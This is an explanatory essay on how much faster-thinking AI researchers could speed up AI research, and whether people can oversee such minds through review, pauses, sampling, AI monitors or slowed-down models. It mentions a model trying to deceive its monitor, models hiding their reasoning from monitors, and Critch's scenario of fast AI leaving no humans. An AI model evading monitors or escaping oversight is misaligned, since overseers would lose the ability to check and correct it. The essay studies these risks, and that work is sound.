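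They support the symmetry with a thought experiment about aliens who think 50 times slower than people but have similar computers. The aliens could ask how much they would gain from thinking at human speed. If they concluded that their limited compute would make the extra thinking nearly worthless, they would be wrong, at least if the guess about SlowCorp is right. We could be making the same mistake about minds faster than ours. Anyone who thinks our case is different needs evidence that human researchers happen to be close to the point where more thought stops helping.

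Twenty is also a more cautious guess than it looks. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that adding staff helps much less at the second step, with a parallel exponent of about 0.3 instead of 0.7. Having 50 times as many researchers is then worth a factor of 50^0.3, or about 3.2. They also have 50 times as long to think, so the total research labour is worth

50 × 50^0.3 ≈ 160

times NormalCorp's, before counting their greater talent. A guess of 20 is an eighth of that, so it already assumes that fixed compute wastes most of the extra thinking.

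By Amdahl's law, if a factor of 160 falls to 20, waiting takes up a little over 4% of NormalCorp's year. That sounds low for a company whose researchers depend on their chips for nearly everything. But this calculation assumes the same experiments are run, and a company with too many ideas and too few chips could choose its experiments more carefully.

Twenty times the algorithmic progress doesn't mean 20 years of AI progress in one year. AI improves partly because companies buy more chips, which wouldn't arrive any sooner, and each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Greenblatt and Lifland think that if such a workforce did speed up algorithmic research more than 20-fold, it would be hard to avoid at least three years' worth of overall progress within a year.

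### Where the symmetry may fail

A researcher at SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips to themselves but only a week to use them, which is too short to finish a normal large training run. AI companies developed their methods for thousands of researchers working over months. If time had always been short and chips plentiful, they would have learned to finish training runs in a day and to automate the routine tuning that people now do by hand.

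SlowCorp therefore has too little thinking time and methods that suit a different kind of company. Only the first handicap becomes an advantage for AutomatedCorp, which would also start with unsuitable methods. AutomatedCorp could probably fix this, because its researchers would have years of subjective time to develop new methods. But the objection still weakens the argument, because to learn anything about AutomatedCorp we should picture a SlowCorp that has had its constraints from the beginning, and it is hard to intuit how well that company would do.

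A related objection is that companies already balance what they spend on staff and on chips. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat with land and water. Cutting a farm's water to a hundredth would greatly reduce its harvest, but giving it a hundred times as much would add hardly any wheat. They doubt that AI research is so finely balanced, because the compute it uses has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, without making either staff or compute useless.

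Researchers had 12 years to adapt to that growth, and AutomatedCorp would have to adapt much faster, which makes the history less reassuring. But AutomatedCorp would be moving back towards a ratio of compute to researchers that the field has worked with before. AlexNet's inventors trained it on two gaming graphics cards, which together are far slower than the single H100 that each AutomatedCorp researcher gets.

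A week is also an unnaturally short time for people to do research. A new team can spend a week just learning how the code works, so a year may be worth much more than 50 separate weeks. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks to make up for this. They add that 50 continuous years may also be worth more than 50 separate years, but concede that the week probably hurts SlowCorp more than the 50 years help AutomatedCorp.

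#### When only a large experiment will do

The most serious objection is that some lessons appear only in large models, which nobody can afford to train often. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites experiments in which Gundlach and colleagues retrained old kinds of model with and without particular improvements. They accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of only 2.6. A researcher who tried the scale-dependent changes only on small models could have missed most of their value.

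Greenblatt and Lifland expect that by the time AutomatedCorp exists, better methods will let it train a model about as good as GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, in a week on 100 H100s. On their assumptions, running the researchers takes a fifth of the company's 10 million chips. The other 8 million could do roughly 80,000 of these training runs at once, or about 4 million a year.

That is plenty for the company, but each researcher gets only about 20 runs a year. At 50 times human speed, this is one run every 2.4 years of the researcher's own time. If a run takes a week of real time, the researcher also waits nearly a subjective year for the result. The company can shorten the wait by spreading the run over more chips, but that doesn't increase the number of runs.

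AutomatedCorp could run far fewer of the largest experiments. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine that training the AI researchers themselves took about 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, 200,000 times as many as the GPT-4-level run. Even if AutomatedCorp did nothing else with its 8 million chips, it could repeat training on that scale only about 20 times a year. Its 200,000 researchers would have to share those runs, and thinking faster would not increase the number.

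The speedup depends heavily on how large the researchers' experiments need to be. If they can learn most things from models a few years behind the best, fast minds can run many useful experiments. But if every important idea needs a full-scale test, the company can run perhaps 20 of those tests a year.

### How far thinking can replace compute

Economists ask, more generally, how much a company can gain by thinking more when its number of chips is fixed. Thinking can substitute for some compute, because researchers could catch mistakes before starting a run, drop bad ideas without testing them, and design small experiments that are as informative as large ones.

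We can calculate the effect using Jones's θ, which describes how strongly the weakest tasks hold back the rest. Suppose thinking and experiments count equally, and thinking rises 160-fold, as at AutomatedCorp, while experimental compute stays the same.

| How well thinking replaces experiments | θ | Research speeds up by |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | minus infinity | nothing |
| Poorly | −1 | 2.0 times |
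| Moderately | 0 | 13 times |
| Well | 0.5 | 47 times |
| Perfectly | 1 | 80 times |

In this example, a 20-fold speedup needs a θ of about 0.15. The typical value for scientific and technical fields was about −1, which would make research only twice as fast. So people who fully agree about how the AI researchers work internally can still disagree by a factor of ten about how much they would speed up research.

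Nobody knows how easily researchers can substitute for compute in AI research. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this from how companies responded when the relative prices of the two changed, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. According to Tadepalli, estimates range from no substitution at all to fairly easy substitution. One reason for the uncertainty is that useful experiments may have to get larger as the best models do. If so, a company with fixed compute would fall increasingly short of what it needs.

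Cunningham and colleagues suggest how AI companies could find out whether labour or compute makes more difference to research progress. The best method would be to give research teams random amounts of each, but this would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute and with twice both. If doubling only the researchers added almost nothing, while doubling both nearly doubled progress, compute would be the bottleneck.

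### Whether the acceleration would sustain itself

A company could speed up its research 20-fold and then slow down again as ideas got harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues ask when the acceleration would instead be self-sustaining, which they define as AI progress that keeps getting faster with no further growth in people, chips or other outside resources.

They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Their rough calculation runs as follows:

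1. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so a doubling of effort has gone with about a doubling of efficiency.
2. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
3. For the loop to keep going, those 4.5 points must make AI useful enough to double research effort again.
4. That requires each point to raise research productivity by about 15%.

So far, engineers' productivity seems to have risen by about 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by the spring of 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

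Even 9% is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gain. But the 9% figure is an average over the whole period, and recent points are probably worth more than early ones. So the calculation doesn't rule out AI companies crossing the threshold soon.

It also doesn't isolate speed. An engineer may get more done because the AI is cleverer, because it answers faster or because more copies of it are running. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Most of that growth must have come from more copies or longer reasoning, since nothing suggests that the models became anywhere near 100 times faster.

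An acceleration could also start and then stop. AI will probably help most with improvements that a computer can check, and some of these can yield only limited gains. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as fast. Once AI had made the easy gains, progress would again depend on the parts of research that AI had not sped up.

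#### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli divides AI progress into capability, which is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, which is how much research AI gets out of each unit of compute on those tasks. In Tadepalli's model, a self-sustaining acceleration needs both to improve fast enough, and neither can replace the other.

If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck. Under Tadepalli's central estimate of how well tasks substitute for one another, AI that could do half of all research tasks would speed up research at most sixfold, even if its labour were free and unlimited. If it could do 90% of them, the limit would be about 370-fold. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same compute over more tasks, so its supply of AI labour never grows.

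Efficiency and capability both have to improve faster than ideas get harder to find. For efficiency, each doubling of cumulative research must at least double the work AI does with the same compute. Tadepalli estimates that it multiplies that work by 2.1, which is barely enough. Capability seems to be growing much faster than necessary. The longest tasks that AI can usually complete, measured by how long they take people, have doubled in length every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research that still required people.

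Because all the data are uncertain, Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges. The results were:

| Which condition held | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Both, giving a self-sustaining acceleration | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that the 49% only reflects how widely the published estimates vary, and is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration. The disagreement about efficiency progress affects the result most. An acceleration almost never happened in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happened in 85% of the runs in the fastest fifth.

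Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, so it can't settle the argument about AutomatedCorp. It also treats an efficiency gain as an increase in the number of AI researchers, whether the company uses the gain to run more copies or to run the same ones faster. Since faster researchers don't duplicate one another's work the way extra ones do, the model may underestimate the benefit of speed. It doesn't cover a true speed superintelligence either, because such a mind could do every research task and the model always leaves some tasks to people.

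#### The time for one trip round the loop

In these models, each improvement feeds back into research immediately. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that real improvements come in steps. Somebody has to design a system, build it and put it to work before it can contribute to the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time.

How often gains in capability feed back can greatly affect how fast an AI improves. Suppose an AI starts with a capability of 2 on some scale and improves at a monthly rate equal to the square of its current capability. If the gains fed back continuously, capability would become infinite after half a month. If they fed back once a month, capability would rise from 2 to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and reach about 3.3 million after four months. Growth would still be explosive, but capability would never become infinite.

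Ord proves that capability can't become infinite in a finite time if the generation time has a minimum above zero, however large each improvement is. The doubling argument reaches infinity because it assumes that each generation takes half as long as the one before. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the generation time could keep shrinking like that, and expects the fastest growth to end when it can't fall any further.

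Faster thinking shortens only part of the AI research cycle. An AI might rewrite the software around a model in minutes and see the benefit the same day, but a new model must first be trained and a new chip must be manufactured. A very high k therefore helps most with the quickest improvements, which may also run out first.

### The pace of AI research in 2026

AI companies already use AI heavily in their research, so any large speedup should be starting to show. In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. iXBT gives some of the evidence in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI writes more than 75% of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still need work from a person. Between April and September, the share of changes people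 delegated entirely to an AI agent rose only from 7.5% to 11.9%.

Google DeepMind also tracks its models with an index built from 92 tests. Since the start of April 2026, the index has risen by 0.118 points a month, 30% faster than the previous 0.091, but the difference is not statistically significant. The Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to greater investment and more compute. The assessment relied mainly on a survey of 12 senior staff, whose impressions could be wrong in either direction.

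This is much less than a 20-fold speedup, but Google DeepMind is also far less automated than AutomatedCorp. People there still choose the research directions, design the experiments and work out why a training run has gone wrong. As long as they do, a faster agent mostly finishes code sooner, and the code still has to wait for a person. The index measures ability, so more spending can raise it even if nobody works any faster.

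The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded much more confident about six weeks later. In an interview summarised in Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026), he attributed faster model development to advances in recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Google had released four new Gemini models in recent months. Research at the company may have sped up since the October report's data were collected. But more chips could also produce more releases, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, expected to spend around $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026. Without a figure for the effect of AI, his remarks are hard to weigh against the index.

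Anthropic reported that the lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. In a METR survey, technical workers reported smaller productivity gains, of 1.4 to 2 times.

Writing eight times as much code may speed up research by less than eight times. Among the GitHub developers, AI tools multiplied lines of code by 17 but releases by only 1.3. Lines of code also increase when an engineer runs several agents at once, so we can't tell from the count how much of the gain comes from faster thinking.

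Other evidence concerns the models' ability. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Favaro and Clark, of Anthropic, of research decisions made by people and by Claude. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview beat the people 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Recent models generally do better on optimisation problems than people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on them, but they solve few complex debugging problems.

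A higher k would bring the optimisation results sooner, but it wouldn't by itself help a model find a bug it doesn't know how to look for. Benchmark problems also differ from those that arise in training a real model, so these results are only a rough guide to how much research AI could take over.

Some people inside AI companies expect AI to take over AI research soon. iXBT cites a Gladstone AI report in which staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind expected full recursive self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance in May 2026 that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help.

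Those forecasts are about when a company might resemble AutomatedCorp, and they could be right even if fixed compute then kept the speedup close to two. In a METR study from August 2025, forecasters considered the pace itself and estimated the chance that effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The experts' median estimate was 20%, while superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events, put it at 8%. Both groups answered before the gains of 2026, and effective compute can also grow faster because companies buy more chips.

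## Whether people can oversee minds faster than their own

If AI researchers do years of work in a calendar year, somebody has to check that the work is sound and that the AIs are doing what their owner wants. A human overseer works at k = 1 and has to sleep. During the overseer's eight-hour night, a mind with k = 50 does 400 hours of work, or ten working weeks. Between six on Friday evening and nine on Monday morning it does 3,150 hours, which would take a full-time employee about a year and a half.

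It would take many people just to read everything a fast model writes. The fastest version of GPT-5.6 Sol can write 750 tokens, or about 560 words, a second. Keeping up with it would take 135 people reading at the same time, each at 250 words a minute. Covering nights and weekends as well would take a staff of 567 working 40-hour weeks.

Suppose reviewing a piece of work takes as long as a person would need to do it. A mind running k times as fast as a person then produces k hours of work for each hour of review, so the backlog grows by k − 1 hours every hour. At k = 50, a reviewer who starts an eight-hour day with nothing to read ends it 392 hours behind, and would need 49 working days to catch up if the mind produced nothing more.

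Reviewing often takes less time than doing, though. Let c be the time it takes to review a piece of work, as a share of the time a person would need to do it. Keeping up then takes c × k reviewers on duty whenever the mind is running. Alternatively, the mind can stop after each piece of work and wait for approval. Compared with a person whose work nobody reviews, its speedup is

1 / (1/k + c).

For k = 50, this gives:

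| Review time as a share of human working time | Reviewers on duty | Speedup if the mind waits |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 0.98 times |
| 50% | 25 | 1.9 times |
| 10% | 5 | 8.3 times |
| 2% | 1 | 25 times |

If review takes 10% of the working time and the mind has to wait for it, even an infinitely fast mind is only ten times as fast as a person. The owner must therefore hire many reviewers, give up much of the speed, or let some work through unread.

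### People in slow motion

The AI researcher Andrew Critch has spent years explaining why advanced AI might wipe out humanity. Listeners often ask for a story of how it would happen, think of a way to prevent that one, and decide that there is no danger. So Critch now begins with a slow-motion film in which people at a railway station hardly move, and asks the listener to imagine AI systems all over the world making decisions ten million times faster than people. In one calendar year, these systems would have the equivalent of ten million years to act, surrounded by humans who seemed as still as plants or rocks. Since people show little regard for plants and insects, Critch thinks a civilisation with such systems could easily develop into one with no humans left.

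The figure of ten million comes from comparing transistors with neurons, which is a poor guide to speed of thought. But people already look almost like statues in the film, which slows them down only about 26 times, by one viewer's calculation from the frame rates. A k in that range now seems plausible for some work. The film doesn't show what the AIs would be trying to do, and people, unlike plants, can read logs and switch systems off.

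Several people replied to Critch that thinking faster doesn't make the physical world move faster. A drone that flies 100 times as fast has 10,000 times the kinetic energy, and existing drones couldn't supply it. A plan that depends on people is delayed while they read messages and make decisions. One critic worried that the film would make viewers forget these delays.

The delays also give overseers time. If a fast mind designs a factory in an afternoon and builders need a year to put it up, inspectors have most of that year to study the plans. Work done entirely on computers doesn't give them that time, and it is also where the proportional view is strongest. People would therefore find a fast mind hardest to follow in the work where its speed was most useful.

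Even if every action took its usual time, a fast mind could think for longer between actions. One of Critch's defenders compared this to a contest between two firms in which one gets only four days a year. A person facing a mind with k = 100 would have roughly that disadvantage. The slower firm could still win if it controlled something the other one needed, such as the electricity supply, but it would have to decide in advance when to use that leverage.

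Hutter considered what "outsiders", meaning people who don't speed up, would see as a society of digital minds became faster. At first they could record events and study them in slow motion, with a growing lag. At a speedup of k = 50, one day of events takes 50 days to replay at a speed people can follow, so after a year of watching, the outsiders would have just finished the first week.

Hutter expected that the recording equipment would eventually fall behind too, and outsiders could monitor only rough statistics. The fast minds might slow down to talk to outsiders, but a human brain can take in only a limited amount of information, even with a direct connection to a computer. Hutter thought intelligent conversation between the two groups would soon become impossible.

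This describes speeds that grow almost without limit, and current systems are far from the recording problem. At about four characters a token, a model writing 750 tokens a second produces around 95 gigabytes of text a year, which fits on a phone. People run out of time to read written work long before they run out of space to store it. A record of all the model's internal calculations would be vastly larger.

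### Pausing a fast system

An overseer can pause a program, run it more slowly, keep a complete log and replay a decision with one detail changed, none of which a manager can do with an employee. Pausing an agent every night and weekend would leave it 40 of the week's 168 hours to work, but it would prevent a year and a half of unread work from building up over the weekend.

A pause is useful only if someone notices the problem in time. AI companies and testers took at least several days, and sometimes months, to detect their models' unwanted behaviour in the incidents they disclosed in the summer of 2026, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. In three days, a mind with k = 50 would do 3,600 hours of work.

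Stock exchanges have faced a similar problem, because trading programs act faster than people can react. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, major US share indices dropped 5% to 6% within minutes and then rebounded almost as fast. Two federal regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the official report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary.

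At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group started to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and the whole sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier large sale, the same group had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

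High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. That raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. The price fell 1.7% in about the same time.

At 2:45:28, the exchange's computers automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange's operator, said that the market then rose by more than 40 points, or nearly 4%, in three minutes.

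The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, so prices began to recover while the original selling pressure continued. This makes it more likely that the pause helped, although prices might have turned then anyway. Five seconds is too short for a person to work out what is happening, but it gave buyers' orders time to arrive, and people had chosen the conditions for the pause long before they needed it.

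Other pauses seem to have made things worse. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell individual shares had programmed their own systems to stop after a large price move so that staff could assess the risk. The staff had to check whether the data were wrong, how much money the firm had lost and whether its computers could cope. Some firms switched to manual trading but could follow only a few securities because volume had risen nearly tenfold, while others stopped trading completely.

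With so few buyers left, over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed. A shared five-second pause may have steadied one market, while firms pausing separately, each for as long as its staff needed, left another with few buyers. Stopping one fast system can cause trouble if others depend on it and keep running.

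*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) concluded that high-speed traders made the crash worse by trading ahead of slower participants, but did not cause it. It recommended more use of short automatic trading pauses, followed by a coordinated reopening.

Regulators had already moved in that direction. In June 2010, the SEC (2010) approved rules that halted trading in certain shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% or more within five minutes. Two years later it approved a replacement that blocks trades outside a set price band, along with updated rules for halting the whole market, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves Rules Related to ‘Flash Crash’* (2012). A later SEC order explains that trading pauses accompany the price bands to allow for price changes that reflect real news.

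These rules have limits. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well in 2010 but might be too short when there is major news. Markets Media reports that some of the mechanisms meant to reduce volatility broke down in another flash crash on 24 August 2015.

The halts show that people can limit a system they can't follow step by step, if they know in advance what to measure. A 10% price fall is easy to detect, but a research program that has drifted towards a wrong conclusion may produce no such signal. Exchanges can also cancel trades, while many other mistakes can't be undone. The trading programs of 2010 followed fairly simple rules, so they are weak evidence of how a mind would behave if it understood the limits placed on it.

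### Checking instead of redoing

An overseer can sometimes check work without repeating it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but anyone can check in a few seconds that 83 × 97 is right. A computer can check a mathematical proof if somebody writes it in a suitable formal language. In these cases c can be tiny, and one person may be able to keep up with a very fast mind.

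Checking can be slow, as it is for a drug's long-term effects. Running a test on computer code takes seconds, but a reviewer has to read the code to judge whether it will be easy to change next year.

Reviewers can save time by checking a random sample of a mind's work. If 1% of its tasks contain a serious mistake, a sample of 300 tasks has a 95% chance of including at least one, however much work there is in total. But if the mind makes a single serious mistake in 15,000 tasks, the same sample has only a 2% chance of including it. Sampling is therefore a good way to estimate how often ordinary mistakes happen, but reviewers can't rely on it to prevent a rare disaster.

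Software development offers evidence of what people do when they suddenly have more to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44 changes a month, up from 21. The paper's more cautious estimate is that AI itself multiplied submissions by about 1.5.

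More developers were active too, so the company's total number of changes grew 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, which doubled the load on each. The approximate shares of changes that received each kind of review were:

| Kind of review | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved without comment | 50% | 50% |
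| An AI reviewed the change | 19% | 84% |

Human reviewers did not do less work in total. There were 3.1 times as many changes, so the 21% that received commented reviews amounted to about 1.7 times as many as before. But the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. After merging a change written with AI, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. People who read less of the code may also find fewer reasons to reverse it.

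The flat reversal rate could mean that the AI reviewers caught what people would have caught, or that human comments hadn't prevented many reversals. The data fit both explanations. When review became the bottleneck, the company in the study let AI take over much of the reviewing instead of holding the developers back to the reviewers' pace.

Some of the bottleneck remained. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month.

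A threefold rise is also small compared with what a speed superintelligence could produce. If the company's output had grown 50-fold and its staff had commented on the same number of changes as in April 2026, they would have commented on only 1.3% of all changes.

### Fast reviewers for fast minds

An AI reviewer that runs as fast as the AI worker removes the difference in speed. Academic publishing may be moving toward using such reviewers. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, points out that one author with AI can generate more plausible papers in a weekend than a committee can read in a round of reviewing, and expects AI eventually to both write and review the papers.

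*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that AI safety work already typically involves having one leading AI agent review another's actions and written reasoning. Sometimes people have little choice but to use AI for oversight. The business site Inc. Russia describes an incident in which about 12,000 agents coordinated faster than people could follow. Ryan Greenblatt, one of three outside investigators, said there was too much data to make sense of without AI.

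With an AI reviewer, people need to read only what it refers to them. If it refers 1% of the work of a mind with k = 50, and each hour of referred work takes an hour to review, one person has half an hour of reading to do every hour. But that person has to trust the reviewer about the other 99%.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (May 2026) asked 45 scientists to assess human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. The scientists judged 81.8% of the points raised only by AI reviewers to be correct. A panel of three AI reviewers picked out 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel did, but made only 46% of the human panel's specific criticisms.

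The AI reviewers also repeated one another. Two of them made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. The case for using several reviewers assumes that they miss different things. If each misses 20% of serious mistakes, independently of the others, three reviewers together miss 0.8%. If all three miss the same mistakes, they still miss 20%. Adding copies of an AI reviewer is cheap and quick, but the copies may not catch many more mistakes.

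*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) surveyed authors and reviewers after a trial of AI reviews at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. About 54% found the AI reviews useful, while 49% said the AI reviews had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught. Only 14% said an AI review had changed their view of a paper. The survey collected opinions and did not count errors, but its results fit the evidence that AI reviewers work better alongside people than in place of them.

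Reviewing a paper is also easier than overseeing a mind that may not share its overseer's aims. If an AI worker is untrustworthy because of how its developer trained it, a reviewer with the same training may be untrustworthy too. According to Inc. Russia, Simon Willison worries that a malicious model may suspect another model is watching it and try to deceive that monitor. He would rather rely on detailed network logs and conventional tools for analysing them. AISI reported in December 2026 that leading models had become harder to monitor, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

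People can at least test an AI reviewer at their own pace. They might spend three months giving it work with known mistakes and counting how many it finds, then use it for millions of reviews. The result stays useful as long as the reviewer and the kind of work stay the same. If AI research speeds up, both will change more often, and a three-month test could be out of date before it is finished.

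### Running capable systems slowly

An owner could avoid the backlog by keeping k low. At k = 1, the mind would produce one hour of work for each hour of review. One proposal, on the forum LessWrong, is to slow an AI's thinking without reducing its quality, so that weaker but faster overseers have time to supervise it. The post's example is slowing Einstein's brain until the theory of relativity takes 40 years instead of 10.

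The author tested how much slowness handicaps a system by having GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, play the war game StarCraft II, which doesn't pause while a player decides, against the game's easiest computer opponent. The model normally took about six seconds to reply, and the author added increasing delays. The model won all ten games at normal speed, all ten at half speed, nine at a third, seven at a quarter, two at a fifth and none at a sixth. Its plans were still sensible when it was slowed down, but they arrived too late.

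With only ten games at each speed, the exact numbers are uncertain, but the decline is clear. A slow enough system can lose to a much less capable one when both have to act in real time. But nobody in the experiment was trying to supervise the model, so the result doesn't show that people could catch a slowed system's mistakes. The author doesn't claim that slower computers alone would make a superintelligence safe.

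Slowing a mind down also doesn't make its ideas easier to understand. Vinge's dog couldn't find a mistake in a page of algebra, however long it looked. Slowing the mind down solves the problem if it thinks roughly as people do and its overseers just have too much to read. But if the mind is also a quality superintelligence, they may not be able to judge even one page.

The larger obstacle is competition. Suppose two firms have the same kind of AI, and the one that is a year ahead runs it at k = 1 so that people can review everything. If its rival runs at k = 50, and the work is all thinking, the lead disappears in just over a week. If thinking is only 90% of the work, Amdahl's law reduces the rival's speedup to 8.5, and the lead lasts about seven weeks. Having to wait for experiments slows the rival's gains, but the cautious firm still falls behind.

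Providers also have a commercial reason to run models fast. Customers have paid several times the normal price per token for faster service, and a deliberately slow service would save its provider little because of how the hardware works. In the discussion of Critch's film, one participant similarly argued that people who delegate more decisions to AI will have an advantage over those who insist on making decisions themselves. At the software company, an output target was enough to reduce the share of work that people checked, even without a direct race against a rival.

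An owner could give up less speed by having the mind wait only at important decisions. Suppose a mind with k = 50 waits while people fully review 1% of its work, and the review takes them as long as doing that part themselves. The mind still works 33 times as fast as a person. Choosing the right 1% is difficult, because nobody has time to read the rest and find out what the reviewers missed.
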